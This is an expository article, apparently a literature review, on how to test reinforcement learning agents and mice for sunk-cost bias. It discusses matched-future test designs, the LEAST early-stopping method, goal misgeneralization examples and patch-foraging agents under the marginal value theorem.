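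Kazinka and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered the strength of a connection between two areas of the mouse brain. The mice became less willing to quit and showed a larger effect of time spent, while their choices in the offer zone stayed the same. This shows that the connection affects quitting, but attrition could still produce the larger effect. If the share of determined trials in the simple example rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the mouse quits less often and the apparent sunk-cost effect grows from 9 to 16 percentage points.

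Some biologists explain such effects by hunger. An animal that has used energy to get food needs the food more, so the food becomes more valuable to it. This would not strictly be a sunk-cost effect, because the past effort has changed the reward's value. Redish and colleagues object that hunger can't explain why people wait for videos, or why time in the offer zone has no effect.

*Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex* (2025) still used the original measure, testing mice on Restaurant Row after changing the activity of a gene in the front of the brain. The mice showed the usual sunk-cost effect in the wait zone and not in the offer zone, but they showed no effect while the offers were only 1 to 15 seconds long. Both sides could explain this. Short offers are rarely bad, so the mice have few mistakes to reconsider and little reason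 to quit, which leaves little room for attrition.

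## How to test a reinforcement learning agent for the bias

An agent with sunk-cost bias would quit a losing project if it had spent little on it, but carry on with the same project if it had spent a lot. To show this, an experimenter has to keep the project's prospects the same in both cases and let the agent quit when quitting would earn it more than continuing.

A trained agent is in some ways easier to test than a mouse, because the experimenter can save the agent and its surroundings at any moment, replay that moment thousands of times, and change only how much the agent has already spent. But trained agents also fail to quit for reasons unrelated to past spending.

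### Other reasons an agent fails to quit

An agent may persist because it overestimates the reward for persisting. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen when the task changes after training. In its test, an episode can end at either of two places. At first, one place gives a reward of 4 and the other a reward of 2, so the agent learns to head for the first from almost everywhere. The experimenters then cut the reward of 4 to 1 and, for a while, start every training episode in a small zone around that place. The agent cannot leave this zone without ending the episode. According to *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), which uses the same kind of test, the agent gets no explicit signal that the task has changed.

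When Wan and colleagues then started agents elsewhere, those using Sarsa, a simple learning method, still headed for the place that now gave a reward of 1. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two deep reinforcement learning systems that learn a model of their environment, also adapted poorly. One cause of such failures is that some methods update only the value of the state the agent is in, so they correct the estimates inside the zone while those everywhere else still reflect the old reward. An agent with this fault makes the same mistake at the start of an episode, when it has spent nothing. It can recover after training in the other states again.

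An estimate can also be wrong without any change in the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small grid where each move loses a point, one corner gives 50 points, another gives 20, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that cannot see how much time is left learns an average over the cases where it has time to reach a corner and those where it does not. Under the paper's formula, it values a cell two moves from the 50-point corner at about 31. It therefore moves towards that corner even with one step left, when it cannot get there and will only lose a point. It would do the same in that cell however many points it had already lost.

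The agent may instead undervalue leaving because it seldom tried leaving in training. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value only when the agent takes that action, so a few bad early exits can leave a low estimate that the agent never corrects. The risk is greater when the reward for leaving is delayed. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained agents to collect reward from two patches that yield less the longer an agent stays. An agent that left one patch travelled for an average of 58 steps without reward before it reached the other. The agents learned to leave soon enough, but the researchers point out that this can take a lot of trial and error. In a similar task, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that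 an algorithm called R2D2 showed no sign of learning, and they suggest that it may have overestimated the value of staying.

An agent that usually quits early in training will rarely have spent 20 points, let alone tried the exit after spending that much. Its estimates at that stage may be poor, and if they happen to favour continuing, it will quit less often the more it has spent. This would meet the definition of a sunk-cost effect, but more training would probably remove it. To check, an experimenter can force the agent to take the exit in many extra training episodes, including after heavy spending, and see whether it still persists.

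A programming error can have a similar result. In imitation learning, an agent learns from demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020) describes implementations of this method that wrongly give every ending a value of zero. The agent then prolongs the episode as long as it can if the rewards it has inferred are all positive, and ends it as soon as it can if they are all negative. Whether it persists therefore depends on the sign of those rewards, not on how much it has already spent.

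Many agents have no exit action. Liu and colleagues point out that standard algorithms such as SAC and TD3 give the agent no way to end an unproductive episode, so it completes every episode. The experimenter has to add an exit and train the agent to use it before using the agent's persistence to test for sunk-cost bias.

### Routines and subgoals

Some agents choose between multi-step routines called *options*, such as "walk to the door", instead of single actions. Options speed up planning, but an agent may have to finish one before it can choose again, even if it has learned that the routine is pointless.

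Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing routine o from state s, and V(s) the value of choosing a routine afresh in that state. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved that if an agent starts dropping its routine whenever Q(s, o) < V(s), its expected return cannot fall from any starting state, and rises from every state where the agent has some chance of making such an interruption.

To see why, suppose the agent applies the new rule during one routine and then returns to its old behaviour. If it never interrupts the routine, its return is unchanged. If it does interrupt, it exchanges Q(s, o) for the larger V(s). Its average return is therefore at least as high as before. The same argument applies to each later routine, and so to an agent that always follows the rule. For example, suppose a robot has committed to ten digs that each lose it 1 point, and it discovers after four that the box is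 empty. The other six digs would lose it 6 points. If leaving earns 2, interrupting the routine makes it 8 points better off. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the method to agents that maximise average reward per step.

Many modern robots make a similar commitment by choosing a "chunk" of several actions at once. *Action Chunking Proximal Policy Optimization with Feedback Correction* (2026) notes that a robot that carries out a whole chunk without checking its surroundings cannot respond to an unexpected disturbance. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a robot policy on moving objects and found that it worked best when it planned about one second ahead. With longer chunks, the robot kept following a plan based on where the object used to be.

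More frequent replanning did not always help. One version of the policy barely moved during the first steps of each chunk, so if it replanned too soon, it repeated the slow start and never got past it. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to an agent that knows the values accurately and switches only when switching is worth more. The robot replanned at fixed intervals, whether or not the new plan was better.

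An agent committed to a routine will continue until the routine ends, regardless of the resources it has already used. But an agent near the end of a routine has usually used more than an agent near the beginning, so a careless experimenter could mistake this persistence for a sunk-cost effect. The experimenter should offer the option to quit when the agent is free to choose it.

Agents can also keep pursuing a subgoal that no longer earns reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes where they needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.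 *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests for the same test, because an agent that pursues keys for their own sake will make long detours in them.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) reports similar behaviour in a game where agents collect apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Another agent, trained on 100-step episodes, had met situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

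A second experiment by Shah and colleagues looks even more like the sunk-cost fallacy. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost more and more reward, even though it could observe its losses. But it started following the bot before it had lost anything. To show that the losses kept it following, the experimenters would have needed to compare it with an agent in the same position that had lost less.

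### The matched-future comparison

This test is a matched-future comparison like the one in the animal experiments, but with more control over how the agents came to spend what they did. At the start of each episode, a coin toss decides whether the agent loses 2 points or 20 at a gate. The agent then sees how many more points it must give up to reach a prize, and chooses whether to continue or leave.

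Before the test, the agent must learn what the exit is worth. In some training episodes, the experimenter should make it leave at random moments, after both small and large charges. Training should also include many combinations of remaining cost and prize, so that the agent learns when leaving is better.

The random charge ensures that past spending carries no information about the future or about how much an agent values the prize. It also stops an agent that foresees its own bias from avoiding the test by refusing to start.

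The results also depend on what the agent learned about spending in training. If the charge was random throughout training, the agent could have learned to ignore it, so any bias would have come from the learning method or from too little training. In most real projects, though, those who have spent more are closer to finishing. An experimenter could train agents in a task where this is true and make the charge random only in the test, to see whether they have learned to treat heavy spending as a reason to continue. The agents must be able to see the remaining cost directly, because otherwise they would be right to use past spending to estimate it.

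Everything else that matters to the decision must be the same, including the agent's position, the remaining cost, the prize and the time left. The gate should therefore take the whole charge in one step, so that an agent charged 20 does not arrive later than one charged 2.

The agent needs either a memory or a display of what it has spent, because a memoryless policy cannot respond to spending it does not observe. The agents trained by Wispinski and colleagues had a memory and received their latest reward as input, so they could have kept a running total. Fonseca and colleagues gave R2D2 a memory that received its past actions but not its past rewards, which would make steps easier to count than points. The experimenter can check whether an agent has retained how much it has spent by training a small separate network to predict that amount from the contents of the agent's memory.

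The agent should not be able to quit until it has incurred the sunk cost. This prevents attrition bias, since no agent can drop out before then. The experimenter must also count every trial, including those that end early because of a crash or a time limit.

Finally, the agent must quit when its prospects are bad enough. If the prize is worth 5 points and the remaining cost is 60, continuing loses 55 points, and an agent that continues after either earlier charge has probably not learned to use the exit. The agent should also continue when the remaining cost is only 1. If it always makes the same choice, the test can't show an effect of past spending.

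*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar comparison on language models. The models receive a record of either dead-end searches or neutral searches in the same setting, and the test measures how often they change strategy.

### A worked test

Suppose each agent has already lost either 2 or 20 points at the gate. For simplicity, it can now either lose 6 more points at once and collect a prize worth 5, or leave with no further gain or loss. Continuing is worth 5 − 6 = −1 and leaving is worth 0, so every agent should leave.

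Kleinberg and colleagues model a biased agent as one that continues if the value of continuing is at least −λ times what it has already spent. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the value of continuing is −1. An agent that has spent 2 stops, because −1 is below its threshold of −0.2. An agent that has spent 20 continues, because −1 is above its threshold of −2.

This test can miss a very strong bias, because an agent with λ = 0.6 continues after either charge, as does an agent that overestimates the prize. The experimenter can tell the two apart by raising the remaining cost to 9, which makes continuing worth −4.

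| Agent | Cost left 6, spent 2 | Cost left 6, spent 20 | Cost left 9, spent 2 | Cost left 9, spent 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | leaves | leaves | leaves | leaves |
| Biased, λ = 0.1 | leaves | continues | leaves | leaves |
| Biased, λ = 0.6 | continues | continues | leaves | continues |
| Values the prize at 8 | continues | continues | leaves | leaves |
| Has no working exit | continues | continues | continues | continues |

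Only the biased agents choose differently after different charges. Each does so at only one of the two remaining costs, so the experimenter should test a wide range of remaining costs.

### Estimating the strength of the bias

To estimate λ, the experimenter can fix past spending at 10 and gradually lower the value of continuing until the agent continues exactly half the time. If this happens when the value is −1, then −1 = −λ × 10, so λ = 0.1.

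This estimate assumes that the agent judges the future correctly. An unbiased agent that overestimates the value of continuing by 1 point would also be undecided when the true value is −1. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with no past spending. The overestimating agent would again be undecided at −1, whereas an agent with λ = 0.1 and accurate estimates would be undecided at 0. If v₀ and v₁₀ are the true values of continuing at which the agent is undecided after spending 0 and 10, then

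λ = (v₀ − v₁₀) / 10.

This gives a λ of 0 for the overestimating agent and 0.1 for the biased one. An agent with both faults would be undecided at −1 and −2, so its λ would also be 0.1.

Many trained policies choose at random, with probabilities that change gradually as the prospects change. The experimenter can then fit the equation

log-odds of continuing = a + bV + cC,

where V is the true value of continuing compared with leaving and C is past spending. The constant a allows for a general tendency to continue or leave. The strength of the bias is λ = c/b, the effect of a point already spent divided by the effect of a point still to come. If an extra point of future value raises the log-odds by 2 and an extra point of past spending raises them by 0.2, λ is 0.1.

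Recording an agent's probabilities can reveal a sunk-cost effect that is too small to change its choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gives a decision model called Jev an investment question from Arkes and Blumer's study. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses, but the average probability it assigned to investing rose from 1 per cent without prior spending to 6 or 7 per cent with it, depending on the order of the answers.

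### Deadlines and discounting

The value of continuing is easy to calculate without discounting, because it is the sum of the future rewards. But undiscounted tasks usually have a time limit, so the agent needs to know how much time is left. When Pardo and colleagues trained simulated robots without discounting, hiding the time left often made learning fail badly.

A time limit also makes it harder to test agents that spend time instead of points. If every episode lasts 30 steps, an agent that has spent 20 has 10 left, while one that has spent 2 has 28. This difference can justify different choices. In another task from the same work, a car waits behind a queue of traffic. At each step, it has a 50 per cent chance of moving forward if it stays in line. If it overtakes, it has an 80 per cent chance of moving forward and a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

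If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because that gives it an 80 per cent chance of getting out, compared with 50 per cent if it stays in line. With unlimited time and no discounting, it should stay in line, because it will almost certainly reach the exit, whereas a car that keeps overtaking will crash one time in nine. A driver that has waited a long time might therefore overtake because the deadline is close, and an observer might wrongly attribute this to the wait. The experimenter can vary the time limit so that agents that have waited for different lengths of time have the same number of steps left. For example, an agent that has spent 20 steps can have a limit of 30, and one that has spent 2 can have a limit of 12, which leaves both with 10.

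Discounting changes the value of continuing when the remaining costs are spread over time. Suppose the agent in the worked test pays 1 point at each of six steps and receives the prize with the last payment. With γ = 0.9, the costs are worth 4.69 and the prize 2.95, so continuing is worth −1.73 instead of −1. If the agent is undecided at this value after spending 10 points, and undecided at a value of 0 after spending nothing, λ is about 0.17. Ignoring the discounting would give 0.1. Comparing how often the two groups quit does not require this calculation, because both face the same future whatever the discount factor.

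The discount factor can affect whether an agent appears to stay in a patch too long. By the usual standard, an animal should leave a patch when its yield falls below the average for the environment. Wispinski and colleagues' foraging agents stayed 15.8 steps longer than this on average. But the standard ignores discounting, which makes the reward in the next patch worth less to the agent. Compared with the best leaving times for their own discount factors, the agents stayed only 0.9 steps too long, which is not significantly different from zero. Fonseca and colleagues found that DreamerV2 tended to stay slightly too long and that PPO, a common policy-gradient method, stayed much too long. They used the undiscounted standard, so discounting may explain part of the extra time.

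Neither foraging experiment tested for sunk costs, but a small change would allow it. Wispinski and colleagues' agents stayed about 10 steps longer in a patch for each extra metre between patches. This is sensible if the next journey is as long as the last, as it was in every episode, so the results can't separate the effect of the last journey, which is a sunk cost, from that of the next. An experimenter could vary the two distances independently in training and show the agent how far away the next patch is. If agents then stayed longer after a longer journey to the patch, with the distance to the next patch unchanged, this would be evidence of a sunk-cost effect.

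### Tasks with a visible score

If the screen shows a running score, even an agent without memory can respond to its past gains and losses. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) changed only the displayed score in Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man. In different versions, they held the score fixed, replaced it with random numbers, reset it to zero every few steps, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's results changed in every version, usually because it died early.

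This shows that an agent can depend on a number that should not affect its decisions, but it is not evidence of sunk-cost bias. The agent may have behaved differently only because the screen was unlike any it had seen in training. Atrey and colleagues warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally change something else that matters. For a sunk-cost test, the experimenter should start each training episode with a random score, so that the agent sees both high and low scores at every stage of the task.

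The test should also include gifts of points. If an agent continues more often both after losing 20 points and after receiving 20, it may be reacting to any large change in the score. If it continues more often only after the loss, sunk-cost bias is a better explanation. The agent's goal must be to maximise its total score, because an agent that needs to reach a particular score can have good reason to take its losses into account.

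Atrey and colleagues also note that their method would not work well if an experimenter repeatedly changed the score of an agent with memory. Such an agent might remember losing 2 points while the screen shows a loss of 20. It is therefore better to actually deduct 20 points once, before the decision, than to alter the display later.

### What would count for and against the bias

The clearest evidence for sunk-cost bias would be that agents quit less often after a charge of 20 than after a charge of 2, in a test that meets all these conditions. The difference should grow with the charge and appear in several agents trained separately from different random starting points. A thousand trials of one agent show only what that agent does, so the experimenter should treat each trained agent as one observation. Wispinski and colleagues did this with the average leaving times of their 12 agents.

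How much the bias lowers an agent's score depends on the expected return from continuing. In the worked test, each decision to continue loses 1 point. If the larger charge raises the share of agents that continue from 10 to 40 per cent, the average loss across all agents rises by 0.3 points per episode, so the agents are committing the fallacy. If the remaining cost were 5 instead of 6, continuing and leaving would be equally good, and the same change in behaviour would be a harmless sunk-cost effect.

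Agents quitting equally often after both charges is evidence against the bias, provided that they retained the charge and responded sensibly to changes in the remaining cost. The experimenter should also report how large an effect the test could have missed. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports no sunk-cost effect in a language model, with 160 responses in each condition. Where the model never chose to continue, the true rate of continuing could still be as high as 2.3 per cent. This is small compared with the human effect of about 35 percentage points, but an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day could make many mistakes at that rate.

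Agents might also quit more often after the larger charge. This would be evidence against the usual bias, but quitting would still be a mistake if the project was worth finishing. To detect that mistake, the experimenter would need to include cases where continuing is better, such as a remaining cost of 4 for the prize of 5.

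## Experiments with deep reinforcement learning agents

Nobody seems to have run a full matched-future comparison on a deep reinforcement learning agent. Liu and colleagues, who reported the sunk-cost fallacy in such agents at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, instead tested whether agents learn faster when a rule cuts their unpromising episodes short. Foraging experiments come closer to the question because their agents can leave what they are doing for something better.

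### Wasted steps in training

Liu and colleagues studied *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from old experience. The training program saves the agent's every step in a replay buffer and uses random samples from it to update the networks. An agent that keeps walking into the same dead end uses up its training time and fills the buffer with near-copies of the same poor experience. In a plain-language summary, Liu and colleagues describe agents "executing each episode blindly".

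Liu and colleagues' best argument for calling this a sunk-cost fallacy is that the agent continues even when it has little left to gain or learn. Halfway down a familiar dead end, its estimate of future reward is low, and it has been there so often that more steps teach it almost nothing. It still continues to the end of the episode. A person who knew both of these things and carried on would appear to be committing the fallacy. Liu and colleagues write that the agent seems "fixated on the interaction costs already incurred".

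### How LEAST works

Liu and colleagues' remedy is LEAST ("learn to stop"), a rule that runs alongside the agent during training. It keeps a table of Q-values from recent episodes, usually 150 or 250, with one row per episode and one column per step. At step 20 of a new episode, for example, LEAST compares the agent's current Q-value with a threshold, the median of column 20. Liu and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme episodes can distort an average. When they used the average on a task with a four-legged robot, the threshold fluctuated.

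A threshold at the median would be very strict. Once an agent's behaviour has settled, about half of its episodes fall below the median at any given step, however good they all are. An episode with a low Q-value may also be worth finishing if the agent is somewhere new. LEAST therefore adjusts the threshold according to how much the agent still has to learn. It measures this by the size of the gradient, which indicates how far the latest step would change the Q-value network. Let m be the median Q-value for this step, g the current gradient and M the median gradient for this step in recent episodes. The weight is

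w = M / g,

and LEAST stops the episode if

Q < w × m when m is positive or zero, or Q < m / w when m is negative.

Suppose m is 40, M is 2 and the agent's current Q-value is 30. If the gradient is 4, the situation is unfamiliar, so w is 0.5, the threshold drops to 20 and the episode continues. If the gradient is 1.6, w is 1.25, the threshold rises to 50 and LEAST stops the episode. At that gradient, LEAST would stop even an episode with a Q-value of 45, which is better than usual, because the agent has little left to learn from it. In most of the experiments, Liu and colleagues scaled w down by about half, which makes stopping rarer. They also kept the threshold within the range of recent Q-values for that step.

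After a stop, the environment resets and a new episode begins. The policy itself has not changed, so the agent may walk straight back into the same dead end. To prevent this, LEAST adds more random noise to the agent's actions when many recent episodes have ended early. The size of the noise is

σ = max(σ_max / (1 + exp(μ − τβ)), σ₀),

where β is how often LEAST has recently stopped episodes before a chosen step, σ₀ is the normal noise level, σ_max is the upper limit, and μ and τ control how quickly the noise rises. LEAST also changes the number of episodes in its table when the recorded Q-values become disordered. It stays switched off for the first few hundred thousand steps, because early Q-values are unreliable.

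### The maze

Liu and colleagues first tried LEAST in a maze with several long dead ends. The agent was a point that started in the bottom left corner and had to reach the top right, and its reward depended on its straight-line distance from the target. They trained SAC, a standard algorithm, with and without LEAST for a million steps, using five random seeds. The maze had three versions, with what they call horizon lengths of 10, 18 and 24. It isn't clear what these numbers measure, since the appendix gives an episode length of 50 steps.

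As the horizon grew, the ordinary agent's score fell to about 60 out of 100, while the agent with LEAST did nearly as well as before. In the last 50 episodes in the medium maze, the ordinary agent often finished in a dead end, while the agent with LEAST usually reached the target area.

Liu and colleagues take the ordinary agent's low score as proof that poor trajectories had trapped it. They may be right, but an agent can be trapped without counting its past steps. Suppose that an agent loses as many points at each step as its distance from the target, and that it is in a dead end 3 units away. To leave, it must spend 14 steps at a distance of 6 before it reaches the target and stops losing points. With γ = 0.95, the value used in the maze, staying forever is worth −60 and leaving is worth about −61.5, so the agent should stay. Without discounting and with 40 steps left, staying loses 120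 points and leaving loses only 84. In this example, the discount factor and the reward keep the agent in the dead end, and they would do so even if it had started there and had no past steps to count.

After 200,000 steps, LEAST had also reduced the share of experience in the replay buffer that had both a low Q-value and little left to learn, which is the kind the rule removes. The share with a low Q-value and a large learning signal hardly changed.

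### Simulated robots and image tasks

The researchers then added LEAST to three algorithms, SAC, TD3 and REDQ, and tested them on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control the joints of a walking or running body. REDQ is a variant of SAC that averages out errors by training ten Q-value networks instead of two. With five runs each, all three algorithms learned faster and finished with higher overall scores with LEAST than without it. The gains were clearest for TD3, although on the HalfCheetah task it was slower at first with LEAST before ending up ahead. REDQ gained little early on, perhaps because its Q-values were already good.

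LEAST also helped DrQv2, an algorithm that learns from camera images, on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. It cut learning time by about 30 per cent on a task where the agent turns an object with a finger. Overall, DrQv2 with LEAST did better than two methods that improve how the agent processes images, and nearly as well as a third, stronger one.

The results depend on the settings. These are the average scores on Ant, the four-legged robot task, with the standard deviation over five seeds:

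| Episodes in the table at the start | Score on Ant |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4,718 ± 1,069 |
| 150 | 6,310 ± 726 |
| 250 | 6,836 ± 305 |
| 350 | 6,792 ± 328 |

With only 50 episodes, the median is a poor guide, and LEAST presumably stops many episodes that were worth finishing. Starting LEAST too soon has a similar effect. The average score on Ant was 5,492 when LEAST began after 250,000 steps and 6,836 when it began after 750,000.

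In tests on the large maze with ten seeds, adding the gradient weight gave better results than using the Q-value threshold alone, and the noise and the adjustable table made the results more stable. The exact noise limit mattered less. For TD3, four limits gave normalised scores between 0.671 and 0.695, a range smaller than the variation between runs.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that LEAST has too many sensitive settings. They also found that it can make final scores vary more from run to run, which is a drawback for anyone who can train only one agent.

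### Why this is not a sunk-cost effect

The ordinary agents had no exit action, so we can't tell from their persistence how they weigh past effort. LEAST does not give the agent an exit action either. Its stopping rule is outside the policy, and in the published pseudocode the program stores each step before it applies the rule and does not record the stop. The agent therefore gets no reward or penalty for stopping and never learns to stop.

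The policies were also memoryless, and the agent in the maze saw its position but not how long it had been in the maze, so it could not have responded to its past steps. Liu and colleagues did not vary prior investment while keeping the agent's prospects the same, so even with a policy that had memory, their experiments could not have shown whether the agent had a sunk-cost bias.

The wasted steps also don't work against the agent's objective, which is the return from each episode, because starting again can't improve the return of an episode already under way. They do leave the researchers with less useful data from their million steps. LEAST seems to reduce this loss, which is worthwhile whether or not the problem is called sunk-cost bias.

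The designers' convention of finishing every training episode wastes resources, but this over-persistence comes from a fixed rule, like that of a robot that cannot interrupt a routine. The program would finish a bad episode even if it had used no resources so far. Past investment therefore does not explain the persistence, even if one applies the sunk-cost analogy to the whole training program, including its designers.

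LEAST introduces an effect of past time that the ordinary agents did not have. Its threshold depends on the step number, while the Q-value depends only on the state and action. Suppose the threshold is 20 at step 10 and 40 at step 30, because most agents are close to the target by then. An agent that reaches a state with a Q-value of 30 in 10 steps may continue, but LEAST will stop an agent that takes 30 steps to get there. This is the reverse of the usual sunk-cost effect. Stopping the slower agent may be sensible when the episode is about to end, but not when both agents have plenty of time left.

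### Other explanations for the improvement

LEAST ends bad episodes, sends the agent back to the start more often and adds noise. Any of these could help the agent learn. Liu and colleagues did not compare LEAST with a rule that stops just as many episodes at random, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit comes from choosing which episodes to stop.

*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) gives some evidence that resets and noise matter for learning. Farrahi and Mahmood trained a version of SAC on tasks that never end. With simple changes to the reward, it did as well as ordinary SAC or better, so removing the endings need not harm learning. Performance fell when they also stopped returning the robot to a starting position, but they recovered it by making the policy more random whenever progress stalled.

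A random-stopping comparison does exist for language models, which researchers now also train by reinforcement learning. (A later section covers search agents trained this way.) In *ESPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems. A model writes its solution as a long series of tokens (pieces of words), and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Standard training makes the model continue anyway. *ESPO* calls this the "rollout continuation problem", where a rollout is one attempt at the task.

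Their method compares each token the model generated with the one it gave the highest probability. If the model keeps choosing low-probability tokens and its estimate of future reward is low, the method stops the attempt and treats it as a failure. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the larger of two models scored 46.3 per cent with this method and 45.3 per cent with standard training, and the method used 22 per cent fewer tokens. A version that stopped attempts at random, at the same rate, scored only 42.4 per cent, so the choice of which attempts to stop mattered a good deal here. This makes it more plausible that LEAST also benefits from choosing well which attempts to stop, though generating mathematical text is very different from controlling a simulated robot.

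*ESPO* acknowledges that its stopping rule can end attempts that would have recovered. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that stops agents when they are stuck in a false belief, and tests what happens when such a method stops them too soon. The researchers took only successful attempts, which could last up to ten turns, and cut some of them off at turn 3. The more attempts they cut, the less credit the training method gave to useful early exploration.

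No replication or detailed critique of LEAST seems to have appeared, but stopping attempts early has become an established way to save computing time. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as one of several families of methods and points out that each method needs a rule for how an unfinished attempt counts in training.

Stopping attempts early to save computing time is different from cutting losses. *Divergent Paths* (2026), for example, trains a model to predict whether an attempt will succeed, stops the attempt when the prediction is confident enough in either direction, and uses the predicted result as the reward. With a confidence threshold of 90 per cent, it would stop an attempt with a 95 per cent chance of success as readily as one with a 5 per cent chance. The saving in computing time is the same, but stopping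 an attempt because it is likely to succeed does not amount to overcoming the sunk-cost fallacy.

### The marginal value theorem

Patch foraging is a useful test of whether agents persist too long, because the agent can leave and the best time to leave is known. A forager collects food from a patch that yields less and less, and has to travel to reach a fresh one, collecting no food on the way. The *marginal value theorem*, published by the biologist Eric Charnov in 1976, states that the forager should leave when the patch's yield falls to the average rate for the whole environment, with travel time included.

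Suppose every patch gives 10 points on the first step, then 8, 6, 4, 2 and nothing. If the forager stays n steps in each patch and the journey takes t steps, its average reward per step is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n) / (t + n).

| Steps in patch | Reward on last step | Average, 2-step journey | Average, 4-step journey | Average, 12-step journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 1.29 |
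| 3 | 6 | 4.80 | 3.43 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.67 | 3.50 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.29 | 3.33 | 1.76 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 1.67 |

With a 4-step journey, the forager gets the best average, 3.5, by leaving after four steps. The fourth step is worth taking because it gives 4 points, which is more than 3.5, but the fifth gives only 2. With a 2-step journey the forager should leave after three steps, and with a 12-step journey after five.

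A forager should decide when to leave based only on the journeys still to come. If it has just travelled 12 steps but every later journey will take 2, it should leave after three steps, as it would if it had travelled only 2. Staying for five steps because the last journey was long would be the sunk-cost fallacy.

Discounting, which the theorem does not account for, gives an agent a reason to stay longer. In the example with the 4-step journey, an agent that has been in the patch for four steps can earn 2 points by staying one more, but this delays everything that follows. With γ = 0.9, a fresh patch and all the patches after it are worth about 43.9 points on arrival. Their present value is 28.8 if the agent leaves at once and 25.9 if it waits a step. Waiting loses 2.9 points and gains 2, so the agent should leave. With γ = 0.7, the same future is worth about 21.3 on arrival, and waiting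 reduces its present value by only 1.5 points, from 5.1 to 3.6. The agent should therefore stay for the fifth step, although this lowers its average reward from 3.5 to 3.33.

### Foraging agents

Wispinski and colleagues ran an early test of deep reinforcement learning agents on this problem in 2022. Their agents moved around a flat 32-metre square with two patches. The reward in a patch fell by about 1 per cent with each step, and the patch darkened from white to black to show how much was left. When an agent entered one patch, the other refilled. The researchers trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount factors, for 120 million steps each, and tested them with patches 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres apart.

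Discounting accounts for nearly all of these agents' average overstay. Differences between the agents support this explanation, since those with a discount factor (γ) closer to 1 overstayed less, by roughly 2.8 steps for each 0.001 increase in γ.

The average hides some errors, however. Even allowing for discounting, the agents stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early when they were 12 metres apart. If long journeys had made the agents reluctant to leave, we would expect the most overstaying after the longest journeys. Instead, the agents seem to have learned a compromise between the distances and not adjusted it enough. A small sunk-cost effect could still be present, since a strong tendency to compromise would hide it.

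Agents also left at different times under the same conditions. Wispinski and colleagues examined one agent's memory network and found that activity in some units rose faster on visits that ended early. The agent's tendency to leave therefore varied from visit to visit, as Ott and colleagues suggest it does in mice. Any analysis that sorts the agent's visits by time already spent would have to account for attrition bias.

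In 2025, Fonseca and colleagues used a similar two-dimensional task to test whether having a *world model*, a learned model of the environment, helps an agent. DreamerV2 uses one to train its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps. The patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. By the researchers' formula, the best stay is 24 steps at the shortest distance and 40 at the longest. DreamerV2's stays were close to the theorem's optimum in all four maps, though it tended to overstay in at least three of them. PPO, which has no world model, overstayed far more.

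If DreamerV2 took direct routes, discounting explains little of its extra time. The journeys are so short that its discount factor of 0.995 raises the optimal stay at the longest distance only from 40 steps to 41. Discounting mattered more in the experiment by Wispinski and colleagues, where the journeys were much longer.

PPO's long stays may have more to do with poor navigation. The formula assumes that an agent covers one square per step, but PPO wandered between patches. If a 9-square journey took it 40 steps, the best stay would rise from 40 steps to 78. This can't be the whole explanation, because PPO stayed longest on average in the map with the closest patches, where it should have stayed for the shortest time. The same result counts against the idea that long journeys made it stay. Fonseca and colleagues did not tune any algorithm's settings, so PPO might do much better with tuning.

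In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) gave agents with memory a harder environment, where they had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The agents explored first and later returned to food patches they remembered. A statistical model of their choices showed a mild preference for patches where they had already spent more time. This preference may not reflect attachment to a past investment, because the researchers did not control how long an agent spent in each patch. Agents may have stayed longer in patches that were safer or richer in ways the statistical model did not capture, and returned to them for the same reasons. The agents also preferred patches where they had eaten less often, which suggests that they were not simply drawn to places they had used heavily.

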